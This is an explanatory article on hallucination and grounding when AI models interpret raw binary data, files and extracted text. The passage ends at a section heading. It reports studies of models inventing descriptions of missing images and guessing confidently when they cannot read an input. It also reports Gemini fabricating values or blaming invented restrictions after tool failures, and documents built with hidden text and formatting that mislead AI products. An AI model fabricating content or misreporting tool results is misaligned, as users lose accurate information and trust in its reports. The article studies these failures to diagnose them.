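# Hallucination and faithful grounding when AI models interpret raw binary data

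## What raw binary data is, and what it means to read it

A computer stores every file, whether a photograph, a program or a spreadsheet, as a sequence of numbers called bytes. Raw binary data is that sequence before any software has turned it into a picture, a page or a running program. People now ask AI models to interpret such data. A security analyst wants to know what a suspicious program does, an engineer wants to recover the lost source code of an old program, or someone uploads a scan and asks what it shows. The models are mostly large language models, which process text, and vision-language models, which also process images.

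A model can respond to such a request by reading the data or by relying on its prior, meaning what it would answer from the question and its general knowledge alone. Both kinds of response are fluent and detailed, so the user can't tell from the prose which one they got. A hallucination is content stated as fact that the input does not support. A grounded answer is, roughly, one that the input determined. To tell them apart, it helps to know what bytes are and how they reach a model.

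### Bytes, and ways of writing them down

A byte is eight bits, each a 0 or a 1, so it has 256 possible values. Many of those values don't correspond to printable characters, so people use other notations to view bytes. A hex dump writes each byte as two hexadecimal digits (0 to 9, then A to F for ten to fifteen), so 137 becomes 89 and 255 becomes FF. Base64 turns every three bytes into four ordinary characters, so binary data can travel through channels built for text. If the last group has fewer than three bytes, the encoder normally pads the output with equals signs. *Base-N Encodings* (Josefsson, 2006), the internet standard for both notations, sets this rule. Both notations preserve all the data, but a model may still decode them badly.

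Bytes have meaning only when they are read according to a format. The four bytes 49 48 44 52 are the letters IHDR if a program treats them as text, and the number 1,229,472,850 if it treats them as an integer. Most formats therefore open with a magic number, a fixed byte sequence that identifies the format, followed by a header, a block of fields describing the rest of the file. Many files also contain strings, which are runs of text among the other bytes, such as a program's error messages, and anyone can read them with a hex dump and a character table.

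Compression rewrites data in fewer bytes, largely by replacing repetition with short references. Encryption scrambles data so that only the holder of a key can restore it. The output of both looks like noise. Entropy measures how noisy data is, using the formula H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of bytes with value i. Entropy ranges from 0, when one value is repeated throughout, to 8 bits per byte, when all 256 values are equally common.

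High entropy suggests that data is compressed or encrypted, but it doesn't show which, or why. *Bytes to Threats* (2026) describes MalwareFormer, a malware detector that works directly on raw bytes. Its rates of false alarms and missed malware both stayed below 3.5% on data with entropy between 0 and 7. Above that, it flagged too many harmless files, including compressed archives, because it had learned to associate extreme entropy with malware.

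Machine code is the bytes that a processor executes. Assembly is a readable, instruction-by-instruction listing of it, and pseudo-C is the C-like code that a conventional decompiler derives from it. *Large Byte Model* (Störtz, Servia-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026), a project of the security company CrowdStrike, prints a training sample whose code begins 55 8B EC. In assembly, those three bytes are two instructions, "push ebp" and "mov ebp, esp", the usual opening of a function on 32-bit Intel processors. They normally disappear in pseudo-C, because a decompiler treats them as bookkeeping and prints only the function they introduce. Each form is easier to read than the one before it, but further from the bytes. Störtz and colleagues also warn that the tools that produce assembly and pseudo-C are expensive and make mistakes.

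### A PNG header, byte by byte

Here are the first 24 bytes of an image in PNG, a common format for pictures:

`89 50 4E 47 0D 0A 1A 0A 00 00 00 0D 49 48 44 52 00 00 02 80 00 00 01 E0`

The format is public, and *Portable Network Graphics (PNG) Specification (Third Edition)* (Adler, Boutell and colleagues, 2025) defines what each of these bytes means. A PNG file is an eight-byte signature followed by a series of chunks. Each chunk contains the length of its data, a four-letter name, the data, and a checksum for detecting damage.

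| Bytes | Field | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 89 50 4E 47 0D 0A 1A 0A | Signature (the magic number) | PNG; the second to fourth bytes are those letters |
| 00 00 00 0D | Length of the first chunk's data | 13 bytes |
| 49 48 44 52 | Name of the first chunk | IHDR, the image header |
| 00 00 02 80 | Width | 2 × 256 + 128 = 640 pixels |
| 00 00 01 E0 | Height | 1 × 256 + 224 = 480 pixels |

The arithmetic works because PNG stores the most significant byte first. Many other formats store it last, and a reader who assumed that order would get a width of 2,147,614,720 pixels, which is more than PNG allows.

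That is everything these bytes contain. The header has 13 bytes of data, but the extract stops after the first eight. It leaves out the checksum and the five bytes that hold the bit depth, the color type, and the compression, filtering and interlacing methods, so a reader of this extract can't tell whether the picture is in color.

The picture itself is harder to read from the bytes. The encoder transforms the pixels before storing them in later chunks, named IDAT. It usually replaces the bytes in each row with their differences from neighboring pixels. It then compresses all the rows together with a method called deflate, which replaces repeated stretches with references to earlier data and writes the result in variable-length codes. Finally, it cuts the compressed stream into chunks at arbitrary points. To recover a pixel in the middle of the picture, a decoder has to work through the stream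 from the beginning.

Every 640-by-480-pixel PNG starts with these same 24 bytes, whether it contains a chest X-ray or a solid black rectangle, so no reader can tell from them what the picture shows.

### How data reaches a model

One way to give a model the whole file is to paste it in as text, in hex or Base64. The model splits this text into tokens, which are often several characters long and need not line up with the edges of the bytes. In Base64 the 24 bytes above become `iVBORw0KGgoAAAANSUhEUgAAAoAAAAHg`. *Vision*, Anthropic's guide for developers using its Claude models, has sample code that includes a single-pixel PNG, whose Base64 matches this string for the first 25 characters. A model that has encountered that opening often enough can probably recognize a PNG from memory, but it would have to decode the dimensions, which is where the two strings differ.

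A vision-language model usually receives a picture through its image encoder, which turns pixels into something the language part can use. Software decodes the PNG first, so the model receives the picture but not the file or its metadata. Claude takes images in patches of 28 by 28 pixels, with one visual token per patch. Neither side of a 640 by 480 picture divides evenly by 28, so the service pads the right and bottom edges, as Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* explains. The model then works on 644 by 504 pixels, which takes 23 × 18 = 414 tokens.

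A model that receives the file as text can read the width from the header but has almost no chance of working out what the picture shows. A model that receives the file through the encoder can describe the picture, but it doesn't receive the header, so if it gives the width as 640, that number is an estimate.

In the remaining route, a conventional program extracts facts from the file, and the model works from that program's output, including any errors or gaps in it. Störtz and colleagues used radare2, a toolkit for taking programs apart, to get each file's type and processor architecture and to extract its executable sections.

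Commercial products mix these routes by file type. OpenAI's *File inputs* describes sending the model both the extracted text and page images of a PDF, but only the text of a word-processor document. According to OpenAI's *Optimizing file uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise*, that product sends spreadsheets to a Python tool and does not process images embedded in files other than PDFs. The model can therefore receive a photograph if it is in a PDF but not if it is in a Word file.

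### Grounded and correct are different properties

An answer is grounded if the input determined its content and a relevant change to the input would have changed the answer.

A model that has only the 24 bytes might answer that the picture is a chart. The guess is plausible because the Python plotting library plotnine makes figures of 640 by 480 pixels by default, and so does the better-known Matplotlib since version 2.0, according to *physical size of plot*, a thread on the Matplotlib users' mailing list. But even if the answer is correct, it is ungrounded, because a photograph of a cat with the same header would give the model the same 24 bytes and the same reason to answer "a chart".

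The answer does depend on the dimensions in the header. If they were 3024 by 4032, the model might have guessed a phone photo instead. But the question was about the picture's content, which doesn't affect the guess. The guess is also a hallucination, even if it is true, because 24 bytes of header don't support it.

An answer can also be grounded but wrong. A model might read the width field, 02 80, treat the hexadecimal 80 as decimal, and calculate 2 × 256 + 80 = 592. This answer is grounded because it came from the bytes and would have changed with them.

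Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, put the idea of grounding into a formula:

G(θ) = E [ KL( p_θ(· | Q, V) ‖ p_θ(· | Q, V′) ) ]

Here p_θ is the probability that the model θ gives to each possible answer, Q is the question, V is its image, and V′ is another image drawn independently from those that could accompany the same question. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. E averages over questions and images. G is therefore zero exactly when swapping the image doesn't change the distribution of answers. It describes a model's behavior over a population of questions, so it can't certify any single answer. A positive value is also easy to get, since a model that responded only to a picture's brightness would have one.

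Researchers who work with text also separate correctness from grounding. *Teaching Nemotron Greek* (2026), a project on answering questions from Greek documents, scores them independently because a model can be "correct but ungrounded". The geographic benchmark in *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) splits each answer into single claims and judges the source and truth of each one. It counts a neighborhood name as recall if the name is right for the coordinates but absent from the supplied text. A sizable share of supported answers can also be wrong. In *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 judged answers to questions about long conversations. It found that 82.3% of answers from a memory system called SimpleMem were fully supported by the conversation, but only 73.6% were both supported and correct.

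These text scores measure support, though, which is weaker than groundedness as defined above. A judge who compared the lucky answer "chart" with the actual picture would find it fully supported, because the comparison only shows whether the answer and the source agree. Testing whether the model used the source requires changing the source and asking again.

### Three ways for a reading to fail

Sometimes the input never reaches the model because the upload failed, the user forgot the attachment, or the product dropped a picture on the way. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found in *Mirage* that models often fail to detect this and describe an image anyway, a behavior the paper calls a mirage. The intended input can also be missing because the wrong file arrived, such as the misrouted medical scan or stale screenshot that Ahmed and colleagues mention.

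The input may also arrive in a form the model cannot decode. A full hex dump of a PNG contains every pixel, but a model without tools would have to decompress the entire deflate stream itself. An ordinary image viewer does this instantly, so the limitation is the model's, and supplying the image in another form removes it. If the data is encrypted and the key is missing, changing the form doesn't help. Störtz and colleagues excluded packed programs, which show signs of compression or encryption, because the noise made byte-level analysis "close to impossible", even though their model was built specifically for bytes.

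A model can also fail by not using input that was readable. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) used 197 pairs of images, each an ordinary image and a copy edited to change the correct count, such as an ostrich with two legs and the same ostrich with three. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, counted correctly on 138 of the ordinary images and 6 of the edited ones. In 131 of the 138 pairs where it counted the ordinary image correctly, it gave the same answer for the edited copy.

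Zhou and colleagues then trained small classifiers, known as probes, to read the count from the model's internal states. When the model gave the familiar number, a probe at some intermediate layer put more than half its probability on the true count in 49.8% of cases, and in 62.5% for the larger 7B version. A probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not be able to use it. These are also small models, far behind the best of late 2026, so the rates shouldn't be assumed to hold for stronger ones. Still, it is hard to attribute such cases to an illegible picture.

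A sharper picture may not help either. Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, studied eleven open models and found that whether a model follows the image or its prior depends on two independent cues, the clarity of the image and the strength of the prior. Blurring an image made the models rely on it less, but no edit they tried on an already clean image made the models follow it more often. Amplifying the internal components that the models use to read images recovered only 12 to 33% of the cases in which the models had followed the prior.

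Which failure applies depends on the question as much as on the file. If a user pastes in a complete PNG as hex and asks for its width, the model can read the answer from the data. If the width bytes are 02 81, which is 641, and the model answers 640 because that is the usual size, it has ignored them. If the user asks what the picture shows, the model fails because it can't decode the pixels. If the user pastes in only the first 24 bytes, the model has no pixel data to decode.

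## Why a model answers confidently when it cannot read the input

A model given only the first 24 bytes of a picture could reply that they contain nothing to describe. Reporting a missing or unreadable input instead of answering is called abstention. Models often answer anyway, and their answers don't sound like guesses. Elementary probability explains why a guess can sound certain, but researchers are less sure why models guess when they could abstain. They have proposed causes in grading, training and the models' internal mechanisms, and the wording of the prompt also matters.

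### How a guess can sound certain

A model that can read an input X gives each possible answer Y to a question Q a probability P(Y | X, Q), which depends on both X and Q. If the model can't read X, the probability depends only on Q, so P(Y | X, Q) equals P(Y | Q), the model's prior. The mutual information I(Y; X | Q) is then zero, which means that someone who already knows the question learns nothing about the input from the answer.

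Suppose someone sends a model a series of Windows programs, all too garbled to read, and asks which processor each one runs on. From general knowledge, the model assigns a probability of 90% to 32-bit Intel, 9% to 64-bit Intel and 1% to ARM. If it always outputs the most probable answer, it will reply "32-bit Intel" every time. If these probabilities happen to match the mix of files, it will be right nine times out of ten without having read any of them.

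This prior has an entropy of 0.52 bits, compared with 1.58 bits for three equally likely answers, so the model is fairly certain. But the user mistakes its certainty about Windows programs in general for certainty about this particular program.

When a model can't read its input, a longer answer adds detail but no information about the input. A language model writes one token at a time, and each choice depends on the tokens before it. Suppose it gives ten details of a picture it can't see, each with a probability of 0.8 given the earlier ones. The model is confident at every step, but the probability of that exact description is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The details also fit together, because the model picks each one to fit the earlier ones.

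If a model can read part of a file, such as a PNG's header, its guess may depend on that part. It's then cleaner to include the header in Q and let X stand for the pixels.

Abstention is one of the possible values of the output Y, so a model with no access to the input X could put most of its probability on abstaining, but it often doesn't.

### Grading that rewards guesses

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes hallucination to the way developers score their models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, while abstaining scores zero, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero.

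Their remedy is to charge for errors and state the charge in the question. The instructions set a confidence threshold t, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The expected score of an answer becomes

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 an error costs 3 points, and a model that is 75% sure breaks even, since 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2.)

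| Threshold t | Cost of an error | Expected score if 90% sure | Expected score if 60% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0 | −3.0 |

The penalty discourages answers that are probably wrong, but not ungrounded answers that are probably right. The model in the invented example is 90% sure of "32-bit Intel", so at t = 0.75 it should still answer, even though it hasn't read the file.

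Guessing provably maximizes a score that marks answers only right or wrong. The argument that this explains how models behave, which is not a proof, is that developers choose data, methods and finished models by their benchmark scores, so behavior that the scores reward tends to persist. Of the ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may rate "I don't know" below an answer with factual errors.

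*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the journal version, adds experiments with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made more than three times as many errors. When the prompt stated that only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini almost stopped declining, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2% under the same instruction. So its abstentions depended at least partly on the intended use implied by the prompt.

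The same experiments, run in February 2026, included Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. With one exception, these models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but none abstained enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below the zero they would have earned by declining every question.

Kalai and colleagues trace the guesses themselves to pretraining, the earlier stage when a model learns to imitate a large body of text. They prove that even if that text contained no errors, a well-calibrated model would produce false statements about facts that follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Their analysis also covers requests to decrypt a message without the key, which no feasible computation can answer. Reading an encrypted file without the key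 is the same problem, and a model can easily make up plausible contents.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, later tested whether a stated threshold changes what models do, using 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At t = 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only the answer or "I abstain", abstention rose to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it, although a stricter threshold should increase abstention.

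Moon also gave the models the probability that a candidate answer was correct, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.037.

Whether larger models abstain also depends on the prompt's wording. Kumaran and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found that a prompt that worked for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. They then generated 20 paraphrases of the prompt, and 13 of them made Gemma abstain more than 80% of the time at a threshold of 100%. Zong and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, changed only the prompt, using it to describe payoffs and encourage humility and truthfulness. Moon reports that the reward for abstaining affected answering far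 more than the size of the penalty did.

These experiments mostly changed the prompt, not the training, so they don't refute the claim about training incentives. Moon cites 2025 work in which models each trained for one fixed penalty did better at high penalties than a threshold applied from outside. That is some evidence that grading during training shapes abstention. But a user can't undo the incentive by writing a threshold into the prompt, at least with small models. Telling the model that it may abstain has a much larger effect, but it makes models abstain too often. With Moon's extra line, the models answered only 7 to 9% of the questions, while versions forced to answer every question got 35 to 61% right.

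### A refusal that familiar names switch off

In March 2025, interpretability researchers at Anthropic proposed a more specific mechanism based on features, which are patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to recognizable concepts. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model of that time, they found that features for the assistant's role directly activate features for "can't answer the question", so the model declines by default. Features for familiar people, such as Michael Jordan, suppress the "can't answer" features, which allows the model to answer.

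The researchers then changed the activity of the "known answer" and "unknown answer" features, which could make the model act as if it knew things it didn't, or the reverse. They also found some evidence that a hallucination had arisen this way without intervention. The model recognized a researcher's name, which was enough to switch off the refusal, but it couldn't correctly name a paper by that person.

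In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando and colleagues (2025) independently found a similar mechanism. They identified directions in a model's internal activity that track whether it recognizes an entity, such as an athlete or a film. Steering the chat model along these directions made it refuse questions about entities it recognized and invent attributes for ones it didn't. They had found the directions in the base model, before chat training, so chat training seems to have reused an existing mechanism.

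These interventions are good evidence that familiarity affects whether a model answers questions about named people and works. Extending the result to files is an inference. A model may recognize a PNG signature or the name `invoice.pdf` much as it recognizes a famous researcher, and that recognition may suppress a refusal even though the content is unreadable. If so, a model should answer more readily about a corrupt PNG than about the same bytes with an invented format name, but neither group tested this.

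More recent work complicates the idea that refusal comes first. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues examined ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026). Some questions came with a passage that lacked the answer, or with a necessary document removed, which is similar to a missing file. Before a model wrote its first token, they compared its strongest tendency to answer with its strongest tendency to abstain. On 27% of the unanswerable questions, the tendency to answer was at least as strong.

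They then split this difference into the contributions of individual components. The push toward answering built up through roughly the first 80% of the model's layers. The push toward abstaining generally came later and was often too weak to reverse it. Making the components that favor answering ten times stronger nearly eliminated unnecessary abstentions, but making those that favor abstention even a thousand times stronger still left many unsupported answers.

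Removing the components that favor answering flipped 31.7% of cases from abstaining to answering, and only 3.4% the other way. If declining were the default, refusals should have increased. This evidence is not conclusive, because Nguyen and colleagues chose those components for contributing more on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones, and removing them also damaged the models' ability to tell the two apart. Claude 3.5 Haiku may also work differently from these ten models. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that language models in general refuse by default unless something familiar appears.

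Researchers also dispute whether such mechanisms amount to self-knowledge. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don’t Know* that internal states reflect patterns of recall and don't encode truthfulness. The forum post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b* describes a small example in Arabic, where the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai and steering worked on that false association too. A signal that tracks only familiarity would guard poorly against misreading files, since the common formats are the most familiar ones.

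### Training that the text alone can satisfy

For models that take images, Ahmed and colleagues locate the cause in the training objective. Training minimizes cross-entropy, the average of −log of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. Let A be the correct answer and V the image. The best possible model that reads the image has a loss of H(A | Q, V), the uncertainty that remains once both question and image are known. The best model that ignores the image has a loss of H(A | Q). The difference is

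H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q),

which is the information that the image adds to the question. This is a property of the data, unlike I(Y; X | Q) above, which describes a model's behavior. If the questions mostly give away their answers, the difference is small, and so is the reward for looking.

The algebra also applies when V is not a picture, so the garbled programs can serve as an example. A model that reads each file perfectly has a loss of zero, and one that splits its probability equally among the three processors has a loss of 1.58 bits. A model that ignores the file and uses an accurate prior has a loss of 0.52 bits, so it achieves two thirds of the possible improvement over an equal split.

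Real questions can be predictable enough to answer without the image. Ahmed and colleagues tested five commercial models on questions from ten domains, including chest X-rays, documents and video frames. For 46.1% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly without the image. Adding the image raised accuracy by 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points, depending on the domain.

Second, they argue that ordinary training data contains no blank or mismatched images, so the loss never penalizes a model for answering about one. They assume that the model then averages over the images that usually accompany such a question, and in effect describes the most likely one. This assumption would explain why invented medical findings tend to be alarming, since people collect and publish images that show something noteworthy.

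The experiments support this second point better than the first. Ahmed and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, on different mixtures of examples. They counted how often it answered as if a blank or wrong image supported the question, and how often it declined to answer when the image was valid.

| Training examples | Answered on a blank image | Answered on a wrong image, same domain | Answered on a wrong image, other domain | Declined a valid image |
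|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Valid images only | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0% |
| Valid and blank images | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0% |
| Valid images, with refusals for unanswerable text questions | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% |
| Valid, blank and both kinds of wrong image | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |

Retraining on only valid images, as ordinary image training does, made the model answer almost everything. It learned to decline blank images only when the training included them, and general refusal training didn't transfer well. An automated judge produced these figures, and it overcounts unsupported answers compared with human labels, so the differences between rows are more reliable than the exact percentages.

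Ahmed and colleagues also tried the remedy their first point suggests, a training term that penalizes ignoring the image. On its own, it left the rate of unsupported answers nearly unchanged. The mathematical argument that training gives a model little reward for looking at the image is sound, but the lack of training examples that show declining to answer has much stronger experimental support as a cause. Larger models gave somewhat fewer unsupported answers. Before any retraining, the rate on a separate test set was 45.0% for the 7B model, 38.6% for the 32B version and 28.1% for the 72B version.

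The same may hold for hex dumps and machine code, but this too is an inference. If a model's training pairs every listing with a correct explanation and includes no truncated or encrypted listings, the model has had no more practice at declining to answer than the one in the table's second row.

### Clues in the prompt

A prompt usually contains more than the question, such as a file name, an extension, a stated format or a remark about where the file came from. These details are part of Q, so they can make P(Y | Q) more concentrated or change which answer is most likely, even if the model reads none of the input.

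Suppose one of the garbled programs is called `setup_arm.exe`, and suppose such names are 200 times as common on ARM programs as on others. The prior odds of ARM were 0.01 to 0.99. Multiplying by 200 gives 2 to 0.99, a probability of about 67%, so the model now answers "ARM" and is probably right.

Because the answers follow the file names, they differ from file to file in the right way, which can fool a user who tries several files into thinking the model is reading them. Once the name counts as part of the question, I(Y; X | Q) is still zero, and renaming the file would change the answer.

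In their study of missing images, Asadi and colleagues found that even an indirect clue, the benchmark's name in the prompt, raised models' accuracy significantly. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi and colleagues, 2026) also lists dataset regularities among the things a model may rely on while appearing to use an image.

A question can also prompt a confident answer by presupposing something about the input. Ahmed and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B a blank image and asked where the colon was most prominent "from this view", and it chose the upper right quadrant. The question presupposes a view that shows a colon. Requests about binaries often contain similar presuppositions. "What does this function encrypt?" implies that the function encrypts something, and "Which malware family is this?" implies that the file is malware. Examples like the colon question illustrate the effect of wording, but isolating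 it would require asking a neutral version of the question about the same unreadable input.

Asking for a short or direct answer can make a model answer when it would otherwise abstain. An instruction to answer directly raised the rate of unsupported answers in Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 44.7% to 89.9%, without any retraining. Retraining on valid images alone had a similar effect, so it may have partly taught the model to reply in the form of an answer. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to abstain when it was unlikely to be right. At a threshold of 0.75, the model answered 1% of questions, but it answered 93 to 94% when "Keep your reply to a few words." came before the question.

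So a request to name the malware family in one word presupposes a family and leaves the model little room to decline. Models abstain more often when the prompt permits it. With no scoring rule in the prompt, Moon's 12 models abstained on 4% of questions, and adding a line that permitted them to abstain raised that to 55%.

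## Checking what actually reached the model

Before a file reaches a model, other software has to upload it, identify its type, convert it and fit the result into the context window, which is the amount of material the model can process at once. Each step can lose part of the file without an error message. Checking the steps in order takes less work than judging the model's answer, and it can show that the answer isn't worth judging because the model didn't receive the data it needed.

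### Attachment and file type

An upload can succeed without the model receiving the file. In *Files upload not working*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user ran the same request in a loop with two PDFs. Both files had upload IDs every time. In one run the model named them and quoted prices from one, and in another it replied that it couldn't access PDFs. If it had made up a description instead, as models often do when a product drops an image from the prompt, the reply would have looked normal.

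An upload ID shows only that the file reached the server. The logged request and any errors are better evidence of what reached the model, and the request should list the file among the model's inputs. OpenAI's API reference has separate error codes for images that are empty, that the service can't parse, or that it failed to download. If a program catches one of these errors and retries without the image, it hides the failure.

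The software then decides how to process the file based on its type, and sometimes its length. According to Anthropic's *Upload files to Claude*, Claude reads both the text and the visual content of PDFs of up to 100 pages, but only the text of PDFs with 101 to 1,000 pages. Adding one page to a 100-page report therefore prevents Claude from seeing any of its charts. For PDFs sent through its developer platform, Anthropic says it supplies an image of each page along with the page's text.

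Where the user puts the file can matter too. OpenAI's *Uploading files and audio to ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT will analyze images in a PDF attached to a chat, but that embedded images may be missing if the PDF is saved to a project. These rules also change. Under OpenAI's older *File Uploads FAQ*, every plan except Enterprise discarded images in documents. It is therefore useful to record the product's rule on the day of the request and the file type that the software assigned. For a binary file, that type should match the magic number, because a program renamed `report.txt` may go to a text extractor.

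### What the extractor adds, drops and changes

A modern Word, Excel or PowerPoint file is a ZIP archive of text parts, and the Office application applies display rules to them before showing the document. Extractors often skip those rules. Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, tested ten widely used extractors by planting a unique string in each place that can hold text and searching the output for it.

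For 31 of these places, at least one extractor's output differed from what a reader sees by default. In 19, extractors passed on text the reader doesn't see, such as hidden rows, hidden Word text and speaker notes. In the other 12, they dropped visible text, such as footers, footnotes and text boxes. They also changed text they kept. Six of seven spreadsheet extractors returned 1,000,000 for a cell that Excel displays as $1,000, because they ignored a number format that shows values in thousands.

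Li then built documents around five such differences and gave them to eight products in October 2026. The table shows in how many of ten trials the product adopted the false reading without noting a discrepancy.

| Product | Hidden claim added | Footer dropped | Number format ignored | Text boxes reordered | Hidden "un" joined to "authorized" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
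| ChatGPT | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Claude | 10 | 6 | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | 10 | 10 | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Codex | 10 | 10 | 9 | 2 | 10 |
| Claude Code | 2 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Antigravity | 0 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Overall, 64% of the 400 trials misled the product. The last four products are coding agents, which choose their own tools. Claude Code and Antigravity did best because they usually unpacked the archive and inspected its parts, while Copilot CLI and Codex relied on standard extraction. The gap between Claude and Claude Code is harder to interpret because Li asked the chat assistants for a summary and gave the agents more specific tasks.

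These rates apply to a handful of files designed to mislead, but the same features are common in ordinary files. In Li's sample of 2,229 real documents, 56% of the Word files had footers, 71% of the presentations had speaker notes, and 7% of the spreadsheets displayed a value materially different from the stored one.

In a controlled experiment that better isolates the cause, Li gave GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 only extracted text, using four of the five scenarios. All three models gave the false reading in every trial with the output of markitdown, a Microsoft extractor, and the correct reading in every trial with text from a clean version of the same document.

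One question was about a pump's maximum safe pressure, which the manual gave as 80 psi in a footer. The extractor dropped the footer, so the models answered "not stated", as the prompt instructed, which was true of the extracted text but not of the manual. In the number-format scenario, Claude Opus 5.5 checked the total against the line items, and they matched because the extractor had left both unscaled.

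An answer can therefore be faithful to the extracted text and still be wrong about the file. Let Z be the fact in question, X the file, E(X) the extracted text and Y the answer to question Q. If the model receives nothing else about the file, then

I(Y; Z | Q) ≤ I(E(X); Z | Q).

The answer can't carry more information about a fact than the extracted text does. If the extractor removes every trace of a pressure limit, for example, the text carries no information about that limit, and a better model or a second reading of the same text won't help.

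Whether an answer is wrong also depends on what the user wants to know. Li treats the displayed page as the truth, but the file also contains the stored value 1,000,000, which would be the correct total in a budget headed "thousands of dollars". A forensic investigator may want the text that the default view hides. A request should specify whether it concerns the stored or the displayed content.

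Formatting can also carry meaning. In *What the Author Wrote, What the Agent Reads*, Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 to list the requirements that authors had marked in red or highlighted in 76 real policy documents. They scored the lists with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines completeness with precision. The model scored 0.690 when the conversion preserved formatting, 0.150 with output from the converter Docling, and 0.075 with plain text.

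Compared with input that preserved the formatting, the model wrongly listed unmarked requirements about four times as often with Docling's output but less often with plain text, so a missing cue doesn't always produce more false claims. Zhao and colleagues warn that ordinary monitoring would miss the problem because every converter returned well-formed output for every document. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) describes similar problems in PDFs, identifying 25 mechanisms that make the extracted text differ from the visible page.

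A reviewer can detect all of this by saving the extracted text, with the extractor's name and version, and comparing it with the file as its own application displays it. Li's tool, Prism, automates much of this comparison by applying the Office format's display rules. It flagged 5 of 193 harmless documents, and some of those flags pointed to real differences.

### A constant that the tools could not read

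When the binary is a program, the extractor is often a set of tools that the model calls. In *LLM-Assisted Generation of Pseudo-C2 Servers for IoT Malware Dynamic Analysis*, Hasui, Matsugaya and colleagues (2026) connected Claude to Ghidra, a reverse-engineering program that turns machine code into pseudo-C. They wanted to learn how Mirai, malware that infects internet-connected devices, communicates with the server that controls it.

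Claude Opus 4.5 got all 20 protocol details right. But Mirai's source code leaked in 2016, so its answers could have come from its training data. Hasui and colleagues therefore changed several values, recompiled the program and gave it to Claude Opus 4.7 in a new session. One change replaced 00000001, a four-byte constant that the malware sends on connecting, with CAFEBABE.

At first the model failed to recover this constant. The interface to Ghidra could return pseudo-C but not the raw bytes at a given address. Hasui and colleagues added three functions, one for raw bytes, one for text strings and one for listing the program's memory sections. The model then recovered every changed value.

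Hasui and colleagues write only that the extraction "did not succeed", so it's unknown whether the model abstained, repeated the old constant or invented a new one. An abstention would have been a sign that the function was missing, but the old constant would have looked like a successful reading of an ordinary Mirai sample.

The model reported the original constant correctly in the first experiment, which apparently ran before the researchers added these functions. It may have read the value in the pseudo-C or remembered it from the leaked source. Readers can't tell which from a score of 20 out of 20, but they could from the tool log if it contains a call that returned those four bytes.

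How a tool reports failure also affects what the model does next. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which Gemini 2.5 Flash was forced to call tools that never returned a usable value. A reply counted as dishonest if it gave a value anyway or blamed an invented restriction. With a typical deployment prompt, none of the replies were dishonest when the tool returned an explicit error, but 45.3% were when it reported "ok" with the value redacted. A tool that can't read an address should therefore return an error rather than an empty result marked as a success.

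### Truncation, overload and failed retrieval

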